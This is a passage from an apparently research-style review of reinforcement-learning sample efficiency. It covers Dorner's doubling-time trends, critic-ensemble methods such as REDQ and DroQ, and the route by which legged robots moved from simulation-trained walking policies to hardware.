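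The economic case for caring about sample efficiency predates Dorner's study. In *Social and Governance Implications of Improved Data Efficiency*, Tucker, Anderljung and Dafoe (2020) asked what would happen if machine-learning systems needed much less data. They knew of no record of how data efficiency had changed over time, and Dorner set out to provide one.

They write performance as a function f(d) of the amount of data d, and assume that more data always helps but eventually helps less and less. An improvement in efficiency can then act as a multiplier:

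new performance = f(a × d), with a greater than 1

If a is 2, one hour of data gives the performance that previously took two. Developers can use this gain to reach the old performance with half the data. Tucker and colleagues call this the access effect, because people who could not obtain the old amount of data can now take part. Developers can instead keep collecting as much data as before and get a better system, which is the performance effect.

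They call robotics a "particularly important example" of the access effect because practice on real robots is expensive. They cite work from 2018 in which improved data efficiency had already let robots learn simple tasks from real-world practice alone. On this view, each recorded doubling of sample efficiency lowers the cost of teaching a robot a new task, until eventually the cost is less than the task is worth.

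Whether the gain really is a multiplier matters a good deal. Tucker and colleagues also consider efficiency that acts like a fixed gift of extra data:

new performance = f(d + c), with c greater than 0

They suggest this form for practice in simulation and for knowledge carried over from other tasks. Suppose that practice or knowledge saves 900,000 samples. A task that used to need a million samples now needs 100,000, a tenfold improvement. A harder task that used to need ten million still needs 9.1 million, a reduction of only 9%. A doubling time measured on easy tasks would badly overstate progress on hard ones. Dorner's results can't show which form is right, but the variation between scores on the same robot is a reason not to assume one multiplier for everything.

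Useful work may also require a far higher score than the one used in the trend. Tucker and colleagues calculate that a robot that does a job correctly with probability p each time completes an average of p ÷ (1 − p) jobs before its first mistake. That is 99 jobs at 99% and 999 at 99.9%. The 0.9-point gain looks trivial on a graph of success rates, but it cuts the number of mistakes tenfold. Knowing that fewer samples are needed to reach a modest score doesn't help a forecaster much in estimating how many are needed for that last gain.

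Large datasets tend to include some rare situations simply because they are large. Tucker and colleagues expect that developers who can get good test results from less data will sometimes deploy systems that have never encountered those situations. They recommend deliberately including unusual cases in the tests.

### Where the estimates are weak

Learning curves are noisy, and Dorner recorded the first time each one reached the threshold, so a lucky spike counts as success. In the invented example above, if the curve from month 12 had briefly touched the target score at 100,000 samples instead of 400,000, the doubling time would have been 6.7 months instead of 8.6. Errors in reading the graphs also don't cancel out, because one that makes a method look better can set a record, while one that makes it look worse leaves the existing record in place. Even if methods never improved, the record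 would tend to fall as more papers came out. Dorner argues that the record changed regularly in most of the graphs, so no single outlier dominated for long.

Published curves for the same method can conflict. On Cheetah Run, the paper that introduced the PlaNet method shows even weak runs (the fifth percentile) scoring around 600 after about a million steps, while a later paper shows PlaNet's average staying below 524 throughout five million steps. Dorner had to choose a source and took PlaNet's numbers from a third paper. Other doubts made little difference. For example, one method may have used 10,000 uncounted steps of preliminary training, but adding them changed no doubling time by more than 0.3 months.

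Tuning is a more serious problem. Most researchers wanted high final scores and had little reason to save simulated samples, which are easy to generate. When some did try to save them, they easily found large gains. Rainbow, an Atari method from 2017, became more than ten times as sample-efficient on a subset of the games when researchers adjusted its settings, mainly by updating the network more often for each frame of play. This required no new idea, yet at 11 months per doubling, a tenfold gain equals about three years of the Atari trend. If interest in saving samples grew over the period, as Dorner thinks it did, part of the trend reflects a change in researchers' goals. Dorner doubts that this explains most of the trend, because the early results would then have needed noticeably more samples than the fitted lines imply, and they don't seem to have.

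The count also leaves out most of the practice that goes into developing a method, because it covers only the final training run and not the failed attempts or trials of different settings. Training OpenAI Five, which played Dota 2, took over three times as long while its developers were still changing the network as it did when they reran the finished design. On a physical robot, those extra attempts would take up real hours, though developers could do some of the tuning in simulation if good settings carry over to the robot.

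Dorner chose popular tasks because they have many comparable results, but tasks probably stay popular partly because people keep making progress on them. The search was also more likely to find recent papers that missed the record than old papers that did. Samples can be counted only once some method has reached the target. Hernandez and Brown argue that making a task possible at all, even inefficiently, is often the largest advance, and sample counts miss it. This omission biases the trend in the opposite direction, so the trend could understate progress in a broader sense.

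For a robotics forecast, the study's biggest omission is progress on physical robots. Dorner looked at three benchmarks that use them, but there were too few published results to show a trend. One benchmark had 31 citations, but only one of the citing papers reported a result on it. The other two had fewer than ten citations each. The study also doesn't measure progress in transferring policies from simulation or in learning from a fixed set of recorded experience. Dorner expects slower gains in learning from recorded experience, because better exploration doesn't help when the data have already been collected. Yet a cautious company may have to rely on such data, since running a half-trained policy on an expensive machine could break it.

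### Which algorithms belong in the trend

An Atari result from late 2021 led to an argument about what such a trend should compare. In a forum post titled *EfficientZero*, the pseudonymous writer gwern (2021) drew attention to a method of that name that beat the typical human tester's score after two hours of play per game. Its developers wrote that it nearly matched the performance of DQN, the standard method of 2015, with 1/500 as much data.

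One commenter called the figure of 500 "kind of a clickbait" because it compared EfficientZero with DQN rather than with the best recent method. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, asked for the gain over the sample-efficient version of MuZero, which EfficientZero builds on. Nobody had run that comparison, so gwern estimated it. With 200,000 frames, the older method reached about 50% of the human score and EfficientZero about 190%. If scores rise roughly in proportion to practice over that range, the older method would need 3.8 times as many frames to catch up. gwern also noted that DQN becomes about ten times as sample-efficient when researchers train it more heavily on its stored experience.

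The advance was 500-fold or about fourfold, depending on the baseline. The implied rates of progress are closer than these figures suggest, because the baselines date from different years. A 500-fold gain since early 2015 means a doubling every nine months, while a 3.8-fold gain since MuZero appeared in November 2019 means a doubling about every twelve and a half months. A forecaster who has the dates can use either baseline, but one who treats the 500-fold gain as a single year's progress will greatly overestimate the rate.

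Dorner joined a related discussion under the name flodorner, and judged the new result a bit better than expected for the year but not wildly off the trend. Another commenter objected to the trend itself. The graph that Dorner had posted included both ordinary Rainbow and the version tuned for few samples, and seemed to leave out several methods designed to save samples. What if the tuned version had come out first, the commenter asked, and somebody had only later run Rainbow for as long as possible to get a high score? The same two algorithms would then have produced a different trend. Dorner replied that many of the omissions came from a change of benchmark, since newer papers used fewer and easier games, and agreed that the early lack of interest in saving samples was a problem for trends over time. (A third participant pointed out that one of the supposedly missing methods was on the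 graph under its earlier name.)

When Dorner wrote the 2021 study, there were too few methods designed to use few samples to fit a line to those alone, though doing so would have been cleaner. Interest in saving samples on Atari had picked up only in late 2019, which left less than a year of results.

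## Why algorithms came to need fewer samples, and whether the trend lasted

Sample counts fell mainly because researchers found ways to learn more from each sample. Dorner found that almost every improvement on both Atari and the simulated robots came from off-policy methods, which train on stored experience. Later methods estimated rewards more carefully, trained more on each sample, or used bigger networks. Most of these changes save samples by using more computation.

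### Reusing stored experience

An off-policy method keeps its past samples in a replay buffer, which typically holds the latest million. Each sample contains the sensor readings, the command, the reward and the readings that followed. After collecting each new sample, the method draws a random batch from the buffer and uses it to adjust the critic, the network that predicts how much reward a command will lead to. In *Randomized Ensembled Double Q-Learning*, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2021) tested a version of SAC that draws 256 samples for each new one, so it uses each sample about 256 times on average. PPO, by contrast, discards its data after each round of training.

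The critic learns by comparing its prediction with a target:

target = reward + γ × (critic's prediction for the next readings and the policy's next command)

The discount γ, often 0.99, makes distant rewards count a little less. Suppose the cheetah earns 4 points on one step and the critic predicts 300 points from the next step onwards. The target is 4 + 0.99 × 300 = 301. If the critic had predicted 290 points from the current step onwards, training moves that prediction up towards 301. SAC's target also includes its bonus for varied commands. These updates need no new experience, and the critic can learn something new from the same sample each time it is reused, because the prediction inside the target keeps changing.

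But old samples come from earlier, worse policies. *WarpSAC* (Wu, Tang and colleagues, 2026) therefore draws recent samples more often. A sample's weight falls steadily for 72,000 steps, then stays at a tenth of its starting value. With a small network, this raised the score on the Control Suite's Humanoid Run from 210 to 467. On tasks that the method could already nearly solve, the benefit shrank as the networks grew. A fast approximate version makes drawing a batch only about 35% slower.

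### Correcting over-optimistic predictions

The policy learns to choose commands that the critic rates highly, so it tends to favour those the critic overrates. If two commands are both worth 100 points but the critic rates them at 95 and 108, the policy favours the second, and the extra 8 points enter the target for the previous step. The critic then overrates that step too, and the error spreads backwards through the episode.

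TD3 counters this with two critics that start from different random weights. The target uses the lower of their two predictions, so if the second critic rates the favoured command at 97 and the first rates it higher, the target uses 97. SAC does the same. Adding the second critic doubles the computation needed to train critics.

Chen and colleagues found that taking the lowest of many critics' predictions makes the estimates so low that learning suffers. They also proved, for a simplified case with a finite list of actions and independent errors, that the average error depends only on how many critics are compared. Adding critics outside the comparison makes the averaged prediction less erratic without lowering it. Their method, REDQ, therefore trains ten critics, but each target uses the lower prediction from two picked at random.

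### More updates per sample

SAC normally updates its networks once per sample. It can make more updates by reusing stored data, which requires no new samples. When Chen and colleagues tried this on Ant, SAC improved slightly with five or ten updates per sample and got much worse with 20.

"Randomized Ensembled Double Q-Learning" (REDQ) traced the failure to the critic's errors, which became large and uneven. Unevenness matters more than size, because if the critic overrates every command by 10 points, the best command still ranks highest, but if it overrates some by 50 and others by nothing, the policy learns the wrong ones. With ten critics, the errors stayed small and nearly even, and REDQ kept improving up to 20 updates per sample.

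REDQ reached 3,500 points on Hopper after 116,000 samples, while SAC needed 933,000. Across Hopper, Walker, Ant and Humanoid, REDQ needed about five times fewer samples than SAC on average. With an additional network that learns useful features from the sensor readings, it needed about seven times fewer on Ant and Humanoid.

But REDQ updates each of its ten critics 20 times per sample, which makes 200 critic updates, compared with SAC's two. To reach 3,500 on Hopper, REDQ makes about 23 million critic updates and SAC about 1.9 million, so REDQ needs seven-eighths fewer samples but 12 times as many updates. Hiraoka, Imagawa and colleagues (2021), in *Dropout Q-Functions for Doubly Efficient Reinforcement Learning*, timed REDQ at 2.3 seconds per sample on a Tesla K80 graphics card. At that speed, the 116,000 samples take 75 hours of computing, for about 15 minutes of simulated hopping. Newer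 hardware is much faster, but a developer training on a physical robot would still have to consider how long it stands idle while the computer runs the updates.

Hiraoka and colleagues cut the time to 0.95 seconds with DroQ, which uses only two critics. It randomly switches off some of their units during training, which provides some of the variety that REDQ gets from having ten critics. It also rescales the signals inside each critic to keep their size steady. DroQ needed about as many samples as REDQ overall, doing better on Hopper and slightly worse on Humanoid.

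Heavy training can also make a network gradually lose its ability to learn from new data. One remedy is to periodically reset some of its weights partway towards random values. *Bigger, Better, Faster*, the leading method in 2024 for learning Atari games from very little play, combines such resets with more updates per sample. The textbook-style overview *Reinforcement Learning* (2024) ranks a larger network as the method's most important ingredient, followed by more updates.

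### Learned models and altered images

Another way to save samples is to learn a simulator. MBPO, from 2019, trains networks on the stored samples to predict what a command will do. It uses these networks to generate imaginary experience, then trains the policy on a mixture of real and imaginary samples, with 20 to 40 updates for each real sample. Prediction errors build up with each predicted step, so the imaginary sequences are short and begin from situations the robot has been in.

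Chen and colleagues reran MBPO with its original code. After 300,000 samples on Ant, MBPO scored 5,774, SAC 2,485 and REDQ 5,369. After 62,000 samples on Hopper, MBPO scored 1,919, SAC 594 and REDQ 3,278. MBPO took about 75% longer to run than REDQ, and on Humanoid it used almost four times as many network weights. Since REDQ did about as well without a model, much of MBPO's advantage over SAC probably came from the extra updates. The model might still have helped to keep those updates stable, which REDQ does with its ten critics.

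Learned models are especially useful when the policy has only camera images. Dreamer compresses each image into a short list of numbers, learns how that list changes, and trains its policy on predicted sequences. TD-MPC2 uses a similar compressed description to plan ahead before each command. *FlashSAC* notes that learning an accurate model and planning with it requires much more computation per training step. Learned models also didn't always save the most samples. In Dorner's data, Dreamer needed at least 200,000 samples to reach any of the chosen scores, and it held the record for fewest samples only briefly, at one score on one task.

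Image augmentation, a simpler method, alters a stored image slightly, for instance by shifting it a few pixels, and trains the critic to give the same prediction for both versions. The policy then doesn't need samples to learn that the shift is irrelevant, though the method requires extra image processing. In *FlashSAC*'s tests, DrQ-v2, a method built on augmentation, used few samples but failed to learn several tasks, including a hard version of turning an object with a simulated finger.

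These techniques help explain why Dorner's doubling times were so short for pixel-based tasks. A policy given only images has to learn where the robot's limbs are as well as how to move them, so early image-based methods needed far more samples than methods given exact joint positions. Much of the early progress came from closing that gap, which can't continue once image-based methods need about as many samples as state-based ones.

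### Larger and steadier networks

For years, critics in continuous control were small. *FlashSAC* reports that they usually had two or three layers and 200,000 to 500,000 weights, because larger critics tended to make training unstable. Much of the work since 2024 has aimed to remove that limit.

The main tool is normalisation, which keeps the numbers inside a network within a steady range. CrossQ (2024) does this by adjusting each signal according to its average and spread over the current batch. At each update, the critic processes one set of readings for its prediction and another for its target, and CrossQ puts them through the network together so that both are adjusted the same way. BRO and SimBa (both 2024) combine steadier critics with much larger networks. SimbaV2 (2025) also fixes the overall size of the network's weights, so that training can change only their proportions.

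*XQC* (2025) offers an explanation of why these measures work, based on how sharply the critic's error rises as its weights change in different directions. If the error is very steep in one direction and nearly flat in another, no single step size suits both. Normalisation makes the steepness more even, as does having the critic predict probabilities for a range of possible totals instead of a single number. *XQC* combines these techniques in a fairly simple version of SAC and reports better results than larger, more complicated methods on 55 state-based and 15 image-based tasks.

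*FlashSAC* uses similar techniques in networks with 2.5 million weights. On 40 tasks with a single simulated robot, it matched or beat SimbaV2, TD-MPC2 and *XQC*'s method while making only one update per sample, like the original SAC. Each update takes more arithmetic, but it makes a twentieth as many updates as REDQ.

### New ideas and better settings

It's hard to say how much of this progress came from new ideas and how much from choosing settings that suit a small number of samples. The tuned versions of Rainbow showed that settings alone could produce a tenfold gain on Atari, although one of them used 32 times as much computation per sample. In continuous control, the result for SAC on Ant suggests that tuning alone could achieve less. Raising the number of updates to 20 worked only after researchers found a way to control the critic's errors.

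The techniques also help old methods. *Functional Critics for Off-Policy Actor-Critic* (2025) added the modern combination of more updates, several critics and normalisation to SAC and TD3, which then performed much better than the originals. The paper concludes that this combination also accounts for a substantial part of its own method's performance. Comparing a new method only with the original SAC therefore makes the new idea look more important than it is.

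Dorner warned that progress could slow if it had come more from tuning than from new ideas, because the returns from tuning diminish and good settings often don't carry over to new problems. In experiments by Wu and colleagues, for example, fixing the size of the weights mostly helped when a method had a million samples from one simulated robot, but often held learning back with 50 million samples from 1,024 robots. On a task in which a humanoid moves a box, *FlashSAC* succeeded 19.8% of the time. When Wu and colleagues removed the fixed weight size and the second critic and favoured recent samples, the success rate rose to 96.4%.

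### Counts after August 2020

Dorner's data end in August 2020. If the fitted trends had continued for the 76 months to December 2026, the best methods would need about 9 times fewer samples to score 1,000 on Hopper, 400 times fewer to score 2,000 on HalfCheetah, and 58,000 times fewer to score 6,000 on Humanoid.

Both Chen and colleagues and *Aggressive Q-Learning with Ensembles* (2021) report how many samples methods needed to reach fixed scores, which allows a first check. The table below compares SAC, first published in January 2018, with the best later method in each paper's comparison. *Aggressive Q-Learning with Ensembles* introduced AQE. TQC, from May 2020, discards its critics' highest predictions. The doubling times assume steady progress between the two methods' publication dates.

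| Task and score | SAC | Best later method | Gain | Implied doubling time (months) | Dorner's doubling time at the nearest score (months) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper 3,000 | 506,000 | 77,000 (AQE) | 6.6 | 16.9 | 8.0 |
| Hopper 3,500 | 933,000 | 116,000 (REDQ) | 8.0 | 12.0 | 8.0 |
| Walker 3,500 | 440,000 | 141,000 (REDQ) | 3.1 | 21.9 | 10.9 |
| Ant 5,000 | 771,000 | 106,000 (REDQ with extra network) | 7.3 | 12.6 | 11.6 |
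| Humanoid 5,000 | 945,000 | 134,000 (REDQ with extra network) | 7.1 | 12.8 | 4.8 |
| Humanoid 6,000 | 2,469,000 | 1,043,000 (TQC) | 2.4 | 22.5 | 4.8 |

Progress is slower than Dorner's fit in every row, though only slightly on Ant. One possible reason is that Dorner's record goes back to 2015 and includes large early gains over much weaker methods. Another is that SAC performed better in 2021 than in 2018, which would make later gains look smaller. The comparison also covers only a few methods, and others may have needed fewer samples.

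The sample counts are rough. In Chen and colleagues' runs, REDQ averaged a score of 3,278 on Hopper after 62,000 samples. In *Aggressive Q-Learning with Ensembles*, the same method needed 136,000 samples, more than twice as many, to reach 3,000.

The trend failed most clearly on Humanoid. At Dorner's rate, the number of samples needed to reach 6,000 points should have fallen almost ninefold between August 2020 and November 2021. Instead, the two newer methods in the comparison, REDQ and AQE, needed 1,862,000 and 1,345,000 samples, both more than TQC. They did learn faster than TQC at first, and after 250,000 samples REDQ had 4,535 points to TQC's 3,038.

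More recent papers are less helpful because their graphs either don't show sample counts or are too coarse to show when a method reaches the old thresholds. *FlashSAC* plots its scores on Humanoid and similar tasks against minutes of computing time. Wu and colleagues do plot scores against samples, but the axis covers a million of them. Even SAC passes 2,000 on HalfCheetah in the first tenth of that range, so the newer methods' crossings are too close to the left edge to read accurately. In 2020, Dorner had to leave out three methods at that score because their graphs also showed too little detail near zero.

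The way researchers set up their experiments limits how low the sample counts can go. Most off-policy methods begin with random movement to collect data for the replay buffer before learning starts. REDQ collects 5,000 samples this way. In Wu and colleagues' single-robot experiments, their own method and the one from *FlashSAC* both start learning only after 10,000 samples. Random movement won't score 2,000 points on HalfCheetah, so these methods can't reach that score in fewer samples than the starting period takes.

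If the trends had continued, methods would now need far fewer samples than that. By August 2020, at least one method could reach each of the three scores within the number of samples in the second column below. The true records may have been lower, so the last column shows the most samples each score would take today if the trend had continued.

| Task and score | Enough samples in August 2020 | Reduction on the trend | Most samples allowed by December 2026 |
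|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper 1,000 | 62,000 | 9 times | 6,900 |
| HalfCheetah 2,000 | 100,000 | 400 times | 250 |
| Humanoid 6,000 | 1,043,000 | 58,000 times | 18 |

The HalfCheetah and Humanoid trends can't have lasted for any method that begins with thousands of random samples. The HalfCheetah trend would have fallen below 10,000 samples by January 2023 at the latest, and the Humanoid trend by about April of that year. Hopper's slower trend could still hold. A method that starts learning after 5,000 samples could reach a count of 6,900, but the published counts are too coarse to confirm it.

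There's some evidence of no progress at the higher Hopper score. The enlarged SAC that *ProDVI* used as a baseline in 2026 averaged 2,926 after a million samples, less than REDQ averaged in 2021 after 62,000. That baseline wasn't designed to do well on Hopper with few samples, so the comparison doesn't show that the record is unchanged.

### Why the counts had to level off

If the Walker Walk trend continued, a policy would learn to walk from a single sample by early 2027, the end of the six and a half years in Dorner's warning.

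The figure of 18 samples for Humanoid is just as implausible. In the version that Wu and colleagues used, the robot has 17 motors and the policy receives 376 readings. A policy that starts from random weights has no information about which motor moves which joint, and 18 samples are barely enough to try each motor once. The policy also has to learn to recognize and avoid falls. For HalfCheetah, 250 samples cover 12.5 seconds of movement.

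A policy could learn a task from far fewer samples if it had already learned from other tasks or from human demonstrations. But the sample count would then exclude that earlier training, so it would no longer be comparable with Dorner's counts, which are for policies trained from scratch. A forecaster could reasonably expect this kind of progress, but the old trend wouldn't be evidence of how fast it will happen.

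The starting period of random movement is partly a convention, and researchers could shorten it, but they have a reason to keep it. Chen and colleagues found that 20 updates per sample on very little data could easily make SAC's training collapse. With only a few hundred samples, the critic trains on the same ones repeatedly and has little data to correct its errors about everything else.

Researchers also have less reason to save simulated samples than they did in 2020. *FlashSAC* can run 1,024 simulated robots at once on a graphics processor, and in that setting it makes two updates for every 1,024 samples, whereas REDQ would make more than 20,000. *FlashSAC* trains on 50 million samples this way, and its developers found that making fewer updates per sample shortened the training time. This makes sense for anyone who trains a policy in simulation before moving it to a robot. Since the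 aim is now to save time, a rise in the number of samples used can be a sign of progress.

Some research has moved to harder tasks. Wu and colleagues tested only the Control Suite tasks with a humanoid or a dog, and left out simple ones such as balancing a pole. The dog has 38 motors, compared with HalfCheetah's six. They also used 14 HumanoidBench tasks, in which a simulated Unitree H1 humanoid has to do things like climb stairs, clear hurdles and keep its balance. Another ten tasks came from MyoSuite, in which simulated muscles move a hand to turn a key or twirl a pen.

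Some of these tasks are much closer to being solved than others. With its smallest network, Wu and colleagues' method scored 924 out of 1,000 on Humanoid Walk, which is close to saturation, the point at which scores are too near the maximum to separate good methods. It scored 101 on HumanoidBench's hurdles task, where success requires 700, and 3,529 on a reaching task, where success requires 12,000. Larger networks may do better, but the hurdles and reaching tasks clearly leave more room for improvement than HalfCheetah.

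The move to new tasks makes the old trend harder to extend, because estimating a doubling time requires results from several years of methods that all reached the same score on the same task. The newer summaries don't provide that comparison. Wu and colleagues report that their method beat *FlashSAC* by 4.5% across nine single-robot tasks, but that figure averages the score over all of training. The gain could come from learning a little faster throughout or from a slightly higher score at the end, so it can't be converted into a number of samples saved.

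## How walking robots got from simulation to hardware

Walking is the real-world skill closest to the classic benchmarks, and the one where policies trained in simulation have had their clearest success on physical robots. By 2022, a four-legged robot using a policy trained only in simulation could complete a hiking trail in the Alps without falling. For forecasting, it matters which trend, if any, would have predicted this result.

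Much of the early work used ANYmal, a dog-sized robot that weighs about 32 kilograms and has three motors in each leg.

### Modelling the motors

Hwangbo, Lee and colleagues (2019), in *Learning Agile and Dynamic Motor Skills for Legged Robots*, trained ANYmal's policies entirely in simulation and then copied them onto the robot. The rigid parts of the body were fairly easy to simulate, but the motors were harder because each one drives its joint through gears and a spring, and several layers of software delay the commands. The researchers spent more than a week tuning a conventional model of the motors. When the robot ran a policy trained with that model, it shook its legs violently and fell before taking a step. The same thing happened with a policy trained as if the motors responded instantly.

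They solved the problem by learning a model of the motors from data. They had the real robot step about for less than four minutes while they recorded the position error, speed and torque at all 12 joints 400 times a second. That gave them over a million examples, which they used to train a small network to predict a joint's torque from its latest readings and two slightly older ones. On movements produced by the finished walking policies, the network's typical error was 0.97 newton metres, compared with 5.74 for the model with instant motors. During training, the simulator used the network at every step:

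policy → desired joint angles → motor network → torques → physics engine → new readings

The team also used domain randomisation, varying the simulator's physics so that the policy couldn't depend on exact values. They trained on 30 versions of ANYmal, with masses up to 15% off and joints and centres of mass up to 2 centimetres out of place, and added noise to the velocity readings. A gait that works only if a leg has exactly its design weight will fail on most of the 30 versions, so training favours gaits that tolerate errors, though the resulting policy may be more cautious than the real robot needs.

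Training used about 250 million samples, equivalent to nine days of simulated movement, and took four hours on a desktop computer. The real ANYmal then ran at 1.5 metres per second, 25% faster than its previous record and slightly slower than the 1.58 it reached in simulation. A separate policy for getting up after a fall trained on 79 days of simulated movement, which took 11 hours to compute. It righted the robot from all nine poses the researchers tried.

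Performance in simulation was still an incomplete guide to performance on hardware. Hwangbo and colleagues found that two policies with different mathematical functions inside their networks could perform equally well in simulation but very differently on the robot. They attributed this to some functions allowing extremely large commands when the robot enters a situation it did not encounter in training.

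### A teacher with perfect information

Those policies ran on flat ground. Rough ground is harder because the robot can't directly measure the friction or shape of the ground under each foot. In *Learning Quadrupedal Locomotion over Challenging Terrain*, Lee, Hwangbo and colleagues (2020) first tried ordinary reinforcement learning with only the robot's own sensors, but the policy failed to learn to walk in a reasonable time. They then split the training into two stages.

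In the first stage, a teacher policy learns by trial and error with privileged information, which is available only in the simulator and includes the exact terrain, the friction and the force on each foot. In the second, a student policy receives only the commands and body readings available on the real robot, including a short history of them. The student controls the simulated robot and learns to copy the action the teacher would have taken in each situation the student reaches. If a foot suddenly stops in mid-swing, for example, the recent readings suggest that it has hit a step, and the student learns to lift the foot higher.

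The teacher took about 12 hours to train, on 800 million samples as calculated from its settings, and the student took another four hours. The simulated ground was always rigid, with hills, steps and stairs that became harder as the policy improved. Yet the real robot walked through mud, snow, rubble and thick vegetation, none of which the simulator could represent. It also carried a 10-kilogram load that had never appeared in training. In a round of the Subterranean Challenge, a US military research contest in underground exploration, the policy controlled two ANYmals through four 60-minute missions without a failure. For walking to transfer, the simulator had to supply enough variety for the policy to learn general reactions, but it didn't have to reproduce the outdoors.

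This policy was blind, so it could not detect a cliff ahead. *Learning robust perceptive locomotion for quadrupedal robots in the wild* (Miki, Lee and colleagues, 2022) added a map of the ground built from laser or camera measurements. Such maps are often wrong. For example, tall grass looks solid, and a shiny floor can look like a trench. The researchers therefore corrupted the student's map in training, with ordinary errors in 60% of episodes, large offsets in 30%, and enough noise to make the map useless in 10%. The student learned to rely on the map when it matched what the robot sensed through its legs, and to ignore it otherwise.

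With the map, ANYmal reliably climbed steps of up to 30.5 centimetres, while the blind policy began to fail at 20 centimetres. The robot also walked at 1.2 metres per second on flat ground with the map, twice as fast as with the blind policy. On the Alpine trail, it covered 2.2 kilometres and 120 metres of ascent in 78 minutes, two minutes longer than a hiking planner's estimate for people. It never fell, though people had to reattach one of its shoes and change the batteries.

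Simulated terrain is usually stored as a grid of heights, which can't represent a perfectly vertical surface, so the stairs in the simulator had slightly sloping fronts. The policy learned to exploit the slopes and transferred poorly to real stairs. Miki and colleagues fixed this by building the simulated stairs out of boxes.

### Thousands of robots on one graphics processor

Training that policy took 120 hours, according to Rudin, Hoeller and colleagues (2021), in *Learning to Walk in Minutes Using Massively Parallel Deep Reinforcement Learning*, who trained a simpler one for similar terrain in under 20 minutes. They used Isaac Gym, a simulator that runs both the physics and the learning on a graphics processor, which avoids the slow business of moving data back and forth. They simulated 4,096 ANYmals at once. Each robot took 24 steps, about half a second of movement, before every policy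 update, and there were 1,500 updates:

4,096 × 24 × 1,500 ≈ 147 million samples

At 50 commands a second, one physical robot would need 34 days to collect that much experience. Each simulated robot practised for 12 minutes. On flat ground, the whole training run took less than four minutes.

The learning algorithm was PPO, which Miki and colleagues also used for their teacher. (The 2019 and 2020 policies used its predecessor, TRPO.) PPO collects a batch of samples with the current policy and estimates whether each command turned out better or worse than expected. It then adjusts the policy while keeping track of how far each command's probability has moved:

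ratio = probability of the command under the new policy ÷ its probability under the old policy

Training raises the ratio for commands that turned out well and lowers it for commands that turned out badly. With the limit of 0.2 that Miki and colleagues chose, there is no further benefit to raising the ratio above 1.2 or lowering it below 0.8. This discourages large changes to the policy, because a batch is poor evidence about policies very different from the one that collected it. PPO goes over each batch a few times and then discards it. This wastes data, but the simulator can replace the whole batch in under a second.

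In simulation, Rudin and colleagues varied the friction, added sensor noise and shoved each robot every ten seconds. They divided the ground into squares of increasing difficulty. Robots that walked off their square moved to a harder one, and those that covered less than half the required distance moved to an easier one. On the real ANYmal, the policy climbed stairs and crossed obstacles, but errors in the terrain map made it less robust than in simulation, so the team limited the robot's speed to 0.6 metres per second. They were aiming for fast training rather than the best possible walker, and planned to add teacher-student training later.

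Adding robots eventually stops helping. With a fixed batch size, each robot contributes a shorter stretch of movement, and PPO needs stretches long enough to connect a command with its consequences. Beyond a certain number of robots, performance dropped sharply.

### Learning on the robot itself

Other researchers trained walking robots without a simulator. In *Learning to Walk via Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Haarnoja, Ha and colleagues (2018) used SAC to teach a real Minitaur, a small robot with two motors in each of its four legs, to walk. Training took about two hours and 160,000 samples, and a person had to reposition the robot between attempts. In *Learning to Walk in the Real World with Minimal Human Effort*, Ha, Xu and colleagues (2020) automated most of the repositioning and trained the robot on flat ground, a soft mattress and a doormat.

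*Data Efficient Reinforcement Learning for Legged Robots* (2019) reports a much faster result. Minitaur first moved at random, and a network learned to predict the effects of the robot's commands. A planner then used those predictions to choose the next movements, which gave the network more data. The robot could walk after 36 attempts, which produced 4.5 minutes of data and took about ten minutes of work with the robot. *Agile and Intelligent Locomotion via Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Yang and Jain, 2020), a Google blog post about the method, estimates that SAC would have needed more than an hour of data. But the robot started with a stable stepping motion, which the researchers had built in for the planner to modify.

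In two 2022 papers, the A1, a commercial four-legged robot with 12 motors, learned to walk without a built-in gait. In *DayDreamer* (2022), the robot started on its back and learned to roll over, stand and walk in an hour, practising partly inside a learned model. In *A Walk in the Park* (Smith, Kostrikov and Levine, 2022), it learned to walk in 20 minutes without such a model. It trained on an indoor floor, grass, mulch and a hiking trail, and a separate learned policy stood it up after falls.

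Smith and colleagues built on DroQ, a method from Hiraoka and colleagues that updates its networks many times per sample. At the speed Hiraoka's team measured on their older graphics card, the updates for 20,000 samples would have taken more than five hours. With faster code and a newer processor, a laptop could finish each round of updates in the 0.05 seconds between commands. Restricting each joint to a narrow range around a standing pose was also crucial. Smith's team credits careful implementation more than any one algorithm, since several ways of stabilizing the critic worked about equally well.

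The table compares the two routes. Sample counts for the physical robots other than the 2019 Minitaur come from Smith and colleagues.

| Work | Where the policy trained | Samples | Training time | What the real robot did |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hwangbo and colleagues | Simulation | 250 million | 4 hours | Ran on flat ground and followed steering commands |
| Lee and colleagues | Simulation | 800 million (teacher) | 16 hours | Walked through mud, snow and rubble |
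| Rudin and colleagues | Simulation | 147 million | Under 20 minutes | Climbed stairs at limited speed |
| Haarnoja and colleagues | Minitaur | 160,000 | 2 hours | Walked forward |
| *Data Efficient Reinforcement Learning for Legged Robots* | Minitaur | 45,000 | About 10 minutes | Walked, with a built-in stepping motion |
| *DayDreamer* | A1 | 72,000 | 1 hour | Rolled over, stood and walked |
| Smith and colleagues | A1 | 20,000 | 20 minutes | Walked forward indoors and outdoors |

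A robot that receives commands less often can practice for longer and still collect fewer samples. Minitaur received about 167 commands a second and the A1 received 20, so 45,000 samples took 4.5 minutes on Minitaur, while 20,000 took almost 17 minutes on the A1.

The two routes differed greatly even on the same robot. Smith and colleagues cite an earlier A1 policy that trained in simulation for a day on 1.2 billion samples, 60,000 times as many as their own policy used. The earlier policy could cross many kinds of ground, whereas theirs learned to walk forward on the surface where it trained. They point out that a policy trained in simulation is limited to what its designers thought to simulate, while a robot that can learn after deployment could keep improving. That is an advantage in principle, but by 2022 the simulated route had produced the robots that could be sent somewhere new and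 told where to go.

Miki and colleagues listed climbing onto high ledges as something their ANYmal policy couldn't do. In *ANYmal Parkour* (2023), the robot climbed onto a platform 0.9 metres high, using a set of learned skills and a separate policy that chose among them.

### Humanoids and the return of stored experience

PPO remained standard for training walking robots in simulation because off-policy methods were more complicated and took longer to run. *FastTD3* (Seo, Sferrazza and colleagues, 2025) adapted the off-policy method TD3 to fast simulators. It runs 128 to 4,096 simulated robots at once and makes only a few updates after each step the robots take, but each update uses 32,768 stored samples. With 4,096 robots and two updates per step, it uses each sample 16 times on average.

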